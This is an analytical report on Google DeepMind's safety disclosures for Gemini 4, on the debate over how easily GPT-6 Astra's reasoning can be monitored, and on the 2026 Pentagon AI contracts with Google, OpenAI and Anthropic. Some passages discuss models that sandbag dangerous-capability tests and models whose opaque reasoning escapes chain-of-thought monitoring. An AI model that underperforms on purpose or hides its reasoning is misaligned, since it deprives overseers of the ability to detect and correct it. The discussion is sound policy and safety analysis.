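| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026, to cybersecurity partners | Safety post after 13 days; full report dated October | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Report covers outside tests for the three misuse risks |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied version 3.0 of the framework and covered misalignment as an exploratory topic. The model did not reach any critical level. With this release, Google did much of what the British lawmakers had asked for, including naming its outside testers.

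Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It considers whether the model recognized tests for weapons knowledge and underperformed on purpose, which matters because an early warning test is useless if the model hides its abilities. The report also finds that AI has begun to automate parts of AI research at Google but has not significantly sped up that research as a whole.

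The staged release of Argon gave some defenders a head start. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google first offered the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa described its safeguards two weeks later in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The framework's exemption for trusted testers could cover the partners' early access, so that access does not prove that Google had finished its assessment by September 30.

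Soon afterward, on October 28, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next model, its strongest yet, in *Gemini 4 Carbon* and advertised its cybersecurity abilities. Google made the model available to businesses and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Publishing a safety report promptly is weaker evidence of ethical restraint in 2026 than it was in 2025, because since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish one by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Google's improvement with Gemini 3 came before that law took effect, so public criticism or the prospect of regulation may have had some influence.

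### Google researchers on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Google safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticized OpenAI for making GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, harder to monitor. They did so in *The case for reasoning transparency*, written for the DeepMind Institute, which Google had just set up to study the effects of artificial general intelligence.

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it solves hard problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). These notes, known as a chain of thought, let people check whether the model is planning to deceive them. *The Information* reported that Astra used a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if this was true, it "may be the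 single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. They argued that competition can weaken a company's incentive to keep reasoning readable, and that regulation could help. Few customers would notice or pay for this precaution.

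The two researchers think developers can design for transparency from the start, and they did not ask companies to stop building more capable models. One proposal is to limit "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace. Сизов (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* that the alternative is to make developers show that they can monitor a less transparent model just as well.

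*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes a seesaw in which models may become safer even as they become harder to monitor. Researchers rely partly on a model's reasoning to find out whether it behaves well or only appears to. This is a difficulty for anyone who defends Astra by arguing that a better-behaved model needs less monitoring.

Shah and Dragan work for one of OpenAI's main competitors. Google was two weeks from announcing Gemini 4, and a limit on opaque reasoning would probably have hurt OpenAI first. But both had already raised the concern in July 2025, when they signed a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. Google's framework also gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a safeguard against models that might undermine human control. Google could make the argument more convincing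 by publishing a measure of opaque serial depth for Gemini 4.

### Lateness and caution

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best evidence that the race made Google somewhat less cautious. The company rushed the model to free users and left the public without test results for almost five weeks. But Google says it tested the model internally before release, and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. Disclosure clearly suffered, as did the UK institute's chance to test the model first.

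Google was further behind in the summer of 2026 than in early 2025, when its lateness had reduced disclosure, yet its report on Argon was much more detailed. The added detail does not show that Google had become more careful, because a company can describe its tests at length and still set a lenient standard for passing them. Six weeks after Pichai told staff to accelerate, James Manyika, a Google executive who helps direct the DeepMind Institute, said that the only AI race Google wanted to join was the race to get the technology right.

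Little evidence suggests that caution made Google late. DeepMind's engineers did not blame safety work for the 3.5 Pro delay, and Google had good reason to offer that more flattering explanation if it was true. Any visible delay from caution with Gemini 4 was also short, as Carbon reached the public 13 days after its announcement.

Safety work before the announcements may have taken much longer. Google does not publish when it finishes training a model, how long the dangerous-capability tests take, or whether reviewers ask for more time. It also has not described any case where the framework stopped or postponed a Gemini release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models have always passed comfortably or whether managers have sometimes overruled a reviewer, as they did with Bard.

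## Google's pledge on weapons, from Project Maven to the 2026 Pentagon contract

Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers what a model can do, but not which governments may buy it or what they may use it for. Google separately promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Less than fifteen months later, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

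### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI, and hired Google to help identify objects in the footage. When word of the work spread inside the company in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to end Google's involvement and to promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned. Google's managers at first defended the project, but in June they told staff they would let the contract lapse the following year.

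Giving up the contract cost Google little at the time. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told employees it was worth $9 million, although leaked emails show that sales staff expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. By 2026 it was using a Maven toolkit from the software company Palantir that included Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

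Days after announcing the withdrawal, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies designed mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The pledge did not rule out all military work, and Google said it would continue to help armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care. The weapons clause also applies more clearly to a purpose-built targeting system than to a general-purpose model that an officer might use to help choose targets.

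DeepMind went further that summer by signing a public pledge, along with its co-founders and Jeff Dean, not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In October 2018 Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

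### The change of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the 2018 principles with a shorter set.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
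| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence to keep the work in line with those principles |
| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same test |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (quoted in Intelligibberish, *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work*, 2026). They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national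 security. They did not explain why this required Google to drop both exclusions.

Hassabis denied that Google had changed its values. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). That April he said in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said Google had always weighed benefits against harms and had updated its rules partly because the world had become more dangerous.

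Hassabis's statement holds for Google's general approach but not for its rules on weapons and surveillance. Google already weighed benefits against risks in 2018, but it also had exclusions that applied however large the benefits seemed. Under the 2025 principles, managers can approve a weapons project if they judge that its benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

Google made the change after several competitors moved toward military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through Palantir. Donald Trump also returned to office two weeks before Google's announcement. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, later speculated that the company feared the new administration would treat it badly if it refused to make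 weapons, but he said he had no inside information.

### The campaign inside Google

Hassabis defended military work to his staff before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. According to CreatiAI (2026), he said at a staff meeting that he was "very comfortable" with the balance Google had struck. Claw Times dates the meeting to January 2026. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, told employees that Google had a "robust process" for judging military uses.

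The same month, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use. In late February, after the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing, Alex Turner began trying to stop Google from accepting those terms. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), is the most detailed record of the campaign, though it gives only his side.

Turner thought Pichai could do without a hundred ordinary engineers but not without Dean, who was then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Turner organized a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed the employees' red lines on weapons and surveillance. About 250 people signed it within a day or two. On March 9, Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not.

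The brief seems to have made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March 18 in which people familiar with the talks said officials remembered Maven and feared that Google might withdraw again. The 2018 protest had thus given Google's managers a commercial reason to resist the next one, because a reputation for giving in to its staff made Google a less attractive supplier.

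Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal and later published a general version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Under its two central limits, Google would not supply AI for a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. It also would not let a government use its AI to search bulk data and build profiles of people who were not already specific subjects of investigation. Google could still supply AI for defenses against incoming missiles, logistics, translation and most intelligence analysis.

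A seven-member board would review contracts that might break these limits before Google signed them, normally within ten business days. Google's chief scientist would appoint the members: four from AI research, two from the part of the company that sells to governments, and one independent expert. The board could not block a contract, but if the chief executive rejected its finding, the override would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff. Google would also have to give those staff 30 days' notice before changing the board's structure or powers.

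This was much less than DeepMind's founders had sought with their nine-member board, which could have outvoted Alphabet. Turner would have let managers overrule the board but made that hard to hide, relying on embarrassment to restrain them. Still, the limits would have conflicted with what the Pentagon wanted. Under the published version, Google would accept an "all lawful use" clause only if it could see the government's legal reasoning and turn down uses that broke the limits. On networks cut off from the internet, it would supply only models stripped of general targeting and profiling abilities. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused such terms, but argues that Google could then have turned down the contract.

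Turner met Dean for lunch on March 17 and suggested that he lead the review board, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but expected an answer to take months. The senior staff never gave Turner their assessment, though he allows that they may have had a legitimate reason. Turner writes that senior managers had assured him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

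More than 560 employees sent Pichai an open letter on April 27, asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted by Daily AI Bites. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner learned of it late at night through a group on the messaging app Signal.

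### What is known of the contract

Neither side has published the agreement. *The Information* first reported its terms, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* gives a similar description, citing people familiar with the terms. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract and would provide access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

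The press accounts agree that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. According to the reported text, the parties do not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, and it "should not be used for" either. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. It must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

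Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the last of these terms to mean that Google must remove a safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* also reports that experts think the wording on weapons and surveillance puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, kept control of its safety systems. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its protections.

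Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses leaves it considerable freedom. In a July letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law bans the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Only the department's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked whether the department planned to change it. Agencies can also buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and have AI analyze it, which legal experts told Nolan could amount to lawful mass surveillance.

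Turner had no inside knowledge of the contract and took its wording from *The Information*, so his essay does not independently confirm it. He also questions managers' reassurance to staff that the Pentagon would get "only" API access. He guesses that the model runs on servers inside the military's own network, where Google cannot see the requests. If so, Google's safety staff could not check the model's chain of thought for signs of deception, a safeguard that Google describes in its Frontier Safety Framework. Unless the military trained people to do this, the model could be monitored least in one of the places where a failure would matter most.

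On May 1 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details. Two months later, Warren complained that Congress had still not received the text of the contracts and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms.

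According to Lawfare, much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon is using "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main rules for federal contracts. If so, a supplier has only the protections it negotiated.

### Google's defense of the agreement

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended military work in a memo to staff the day after Google signed. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defense departments since its earliest days and that staying engaged would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He gave cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and health care for veterans as examples of Google's earlier classified work. Hassabis had made a similar argument in January, when he told staff it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments".

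Google could add that a government answers to voters and courts, while a technology company is unelected. The Trump administration used a version of this argument against Anthropic, saying that a start-up had no right to dictate national policy. But a supplier that turns down a contract leaves the government free to hire someone else. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google itself had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. Google officially attributed the withdrawal to a lack of resources.

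The withdrawal supports Lue's claim that the company has a working review process, at least for projects whose purpose is obvious, such as software for drone swarms. Reviewers have much less to judge in a contract for general-purpose AI, because they cannot weigh the benefits and harms of a classified use that nobody describes to them.

In his memo, Walker also addressed the employees' two main concerns, agreeing that current AI tools were not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He wrote that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs" and noted that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems.

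Google's safety framework contains similar reasoning, which lets the company discount a danger that rivals' models have already created. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply classified networks before Google did, so the Pentagon would have had a capable model even if Google had refused. The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. If free models had met the Pentagon's needs, it would have had little reason to press Google and Anthropic for their models.

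### The critics' case

Turner objects that Google's remaining test cannot restrain it. He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, and that a company that promises only to weigh each case has made no such commitment. He also thinks Hassabis presents a false choice, because Google could have sold AI to the military for uses it judged acceptable and refused the rest, or accepted the contract and lobbied Congress for legal limits.

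Turner also criticizes Hassabis's belief in influence from inside the company. Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby that under real pressure a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing". Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, acts less openly, and has company shares and friendships to protect. Hassabis was in a position to influence the company throughout the negotiations, yet the contract contains no binding limit of the kind employees had asked for. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

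Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who was still at DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*, according to Turner. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that when the deal became public, Kirsch wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there and thought the deal violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told Bloomberg that when employees raised concerns, managers encouraged them to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts.

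Liguori's objections go beyond the contract's wording. She wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil" (quoted in Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also opposed Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel's government and military. Turner's proposal would probably not have satisfied her, because it would have allowed much military work to continue. Google's leaders therefore could not have met all their critics' differing demands by changing a clause.

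### Why the 2018 protest worked and the 2026 protest failed

The 2026 protest involved a far smaller share of the company's employees. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were almost one in twenty of Alphabet's employees at the time. About 1,000 people had signed the 2026 letter by early May, or roughly one in 190. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed.

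Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says Google learned from that dispute and shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that employees had used to organize. She also thinks layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers have weakened their position. In 2018 employees had months to campaign before the contract came up for renewal, but Google signed the 2026 agreement on the day it received their letter.

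Leading AI researchers have much more bargaining power than most employees because rivals compete to hire them. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because Turner would expect such a threat to have secured at least some binding limits in the contract. The inference is uncertain, since Pichai might have preferred losing Dean to accepting such limits. Dean left Google that August, although no public evidence connects his departure to the contract. Google released Gemini 4 less than two months later.

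The contract money is a weak explanation. Google's existing agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, less than half a percent of Google Cloud's $43 billion in revenue in 2024. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay for classified use, if anything. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* cites a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which Google shares with three other companies, as an example of the financial incentives behind the 2025 change. Even that is small for Alphabet, and Google passed up a chance at a contract of similar size in 2018.

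Google could have lost much more than one contract by refusing the Pentagon. By April, the government had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Google had more government business to lose than Anthropic, and the Justice Department was pursuing Google in court over its search and advertising monopolies. Turner cited these pressures in an internal memo predicting that Google would give way. These pressures fit the expectation that a large parent company will find it harder to refuse a customer that also buys its other products.

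Google's leaders were probably willing to sell AI to the Pentagon even without government pressure. Google had removed its exclusions a year before the threat to Anthropic, and Hassabis was already comfortable with military work in January. The pressure may have had more effect on the terms they accepted, such as giving up a veto. This is an inference, because Google has not said that it felt threatened.

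Rivals' willingness to do military work cannot fully explain Google's decision either, since Google had faced it before. Amazon and Microsoft both competed for the $10 billion cloud contract that Google gave up in 2018. But by April 2026, Google's direct competitors in frontier models had accepted the clause, and the Pentagon had punished the one company that refused. Google could now present its decision as normal industry practice, and refusing alone had become more dangerous.

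Each new supplier also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without the next company that refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in May that it was irresponsible to depend on any one partner. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Anthropic also lost a potential ally when Google signed. Turner thinks Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier.

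### Resignations and the union campaign

Few employees are known to have resigned over the agreement. Turner left on June 9. He knew of one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because it cannot rely on individuals to stand firm.

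Liguori followed in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on managing electricity grids more efficiently. The day after news of the contract broke, she stopped working, using sick leave and vacation. In her resignation letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

Most opponents stayed at Google, and some turned to demands the company might find easier to meet. Within days of the signing, employees were organizing to seek greater transparency and better oversight of military uses, two people close to the effort told the Financial Times. By spring 2025, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were reportedly already seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's military contracts. Google refused voluntary recognition in 2026, and in August the two sides still disagreed about which employees the union should cover.

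That disagreement could decide whether the campaign succeeds. If an employer refuses to recognise a British union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, but it generally has to show majority support among the workers it wants to represent. Majority support might be easier to win among DeepMind researchers alone than in a group that includes other Google staff.

Union recognition would still not let employees veto Google's customers. The law requires an employer to negotiate with a recognized union only over pay, hours and vacation, and it protects strikes mainly when they concern working conditions. A strike against the Pentagon contract alone might fall outside that protection. But a union could ask Google to agree to more than the law requires, such as a right for researchers to refuse military work. Staff could also organize through the union without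 relying on the company's mailing lists.

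## Anthropic and OpenAI facing the same Pentagon demand

Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which has a parent company, answered the same demand before Google signed its classified contract in April 2026. Anthropic refused on February 26, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the next day. Both are public benefit corporations, and both said they opposed using their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.

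### The ultimatum

The Pentagon first made the demand in the fall of 2025, while discussing whether to offer Anthropic's model Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told the company to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The private talks stayed respectful, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

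Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

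Anthropic publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

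### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

Anthropic was already an important military supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. Anthropic's policy for these customers allowed offensive cyber operations.

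Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and thought even fully autonomous ones might become critical. But he said current AI was too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable.

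He objected to mass surveillance regardless of how well the technology worked, writing that it was incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that any such surveillance was still legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, and gave the example of personal data that agencies can buy without a warrant. Anthropic did accept foreign intelligence work.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically. It cannot see the military's requests to Claude, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. The limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. They had been in place for about two years, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the military's use of Claude. So the immediate practical stakes seem to have been small, and the two sides were arguing largely about who had the right to set limits.

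### OpenAI's agreement

Before the ultimatum, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen safeguards only for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready, and that it signed partly to calm relations between the government and the laboratories. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply-chain risk.

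The table compares Anthropic's position with the terms OpenAI has published.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
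| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | No use by Pentagon agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |
| Technical control | None after delivery | Models run only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI controls and OpenAI staff involved |

OpenAI argues that its agreement protects against misuse better than Anthropic's original contract did. It has a point about technical control, because a company that runs its own filters may be able to detect and block a forbidden use, while Anthropic could only rely on a promise. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its agreement does not allow. That seems right for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less so for a command system that stays online and chooses targets for weapons elsewhere.

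The agreement drew immediate criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and began renegotiating it within days (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). OpenAI announced the new surveillance terms on March 2.

### Whether citing existing law adds a limit

Critics think much of OpenAI's contract only repeats what the law already requires, and that the Pentagon has therefore promised little beyond obeying rules that it interprets, and sometimes writes, itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so those standards would still bind the Pentagon if the government later relaxed them. OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms.

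The published wording on weapons only partly supports OpenAI's reply. It cites a Pentagon directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the Pentagon could change its policies. Tying the wording to the current directive would not help much, since that directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

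The surveillance wording probably does add a restriction. OpenAI's original contract covered only "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The amendment extends the limit to deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data, which current law often allows. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean either that the ban fits within existing law or that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

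Outsiders cannot settle these questions because OpenAI has not published the full contract. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI had promised a fuller explanation but later told a critic she was not obligated to share the wording.

In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon had released the document in response to a lawsuit. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company. The version signed on February 27 has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon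 blacked out its text. If OpenAI's account is right, the episode shows that OpenAI could win changes from the Pentagon. It also shows that the Pentagon wanted weaker technical safeguards, the part of the agreement OpenAI relies on most.

### What the refusal cost

The lost $200 million military contract was a small part of the cost. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the court that if the government's wider measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars.

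Some of the damage came within days, when agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting off Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year to Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had fears or doubts about working with it. The company also had to fight the government in two courts at once, though its legal fees were probably small compared with the revenue at risk.

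Anthropic had good reason to give the court a high estimate, and the worst did not happen. On March 26, the California court suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and one of two supply-chain designations. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

Losing computing power could have hurt Anthropic more than losing customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic trains and runs Claude largely on computing power from Amazon and Google, and could not have replaced them quickly.

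Amazon and Google kept supplying Anthropic. Google made its large new investment commitment to Anthropic in April, the same month it accepted the Pentagon's terms for its own models. Both companies owned part of Anthropic and earned money from its use of their chips, so they had financial reasons to continue. The law also gave them some protection, because it did not authorize Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

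An independent laboratory can turn down a customer without asking a parent company, but it may not survive the consequences unless other large companies keep working with it. Google DeepMind has secure computing power, but refusing a government demand could put its parent company's other government business at risk. Amazon and Google found it profitable to keep working with Anthropic, and that was enough to protect it, whether or not they endorsed its limits.

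### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's main fear was that Anthropic could secretly disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that the company lacked the access to do this, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

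Lin's ruling cites government conduct that is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, its new cybersecurity model. Lin permanently blocked the designation but, according to MeriTalk, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

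The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority held that this could qualify, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It did not matter that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would shape each one.

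The majority relied partly on an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports linked it to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, so the incident is weak evidence that Anthropic planned to interfere and better evidence that the two sides had stopped trusting each other.

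The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, while Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism was decisive. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the appeals court, although the dispute had been in the press since January. Lin's view is supported by the extent of the punishment, since a department that only wanted a different supplier had no need to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Both could be partly right, because the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, while Lin also had to judge Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban.

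Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She thought the 2018 law targeted deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. This could also affect OpenAI, because it promises to keep control of the safety systems around its models.

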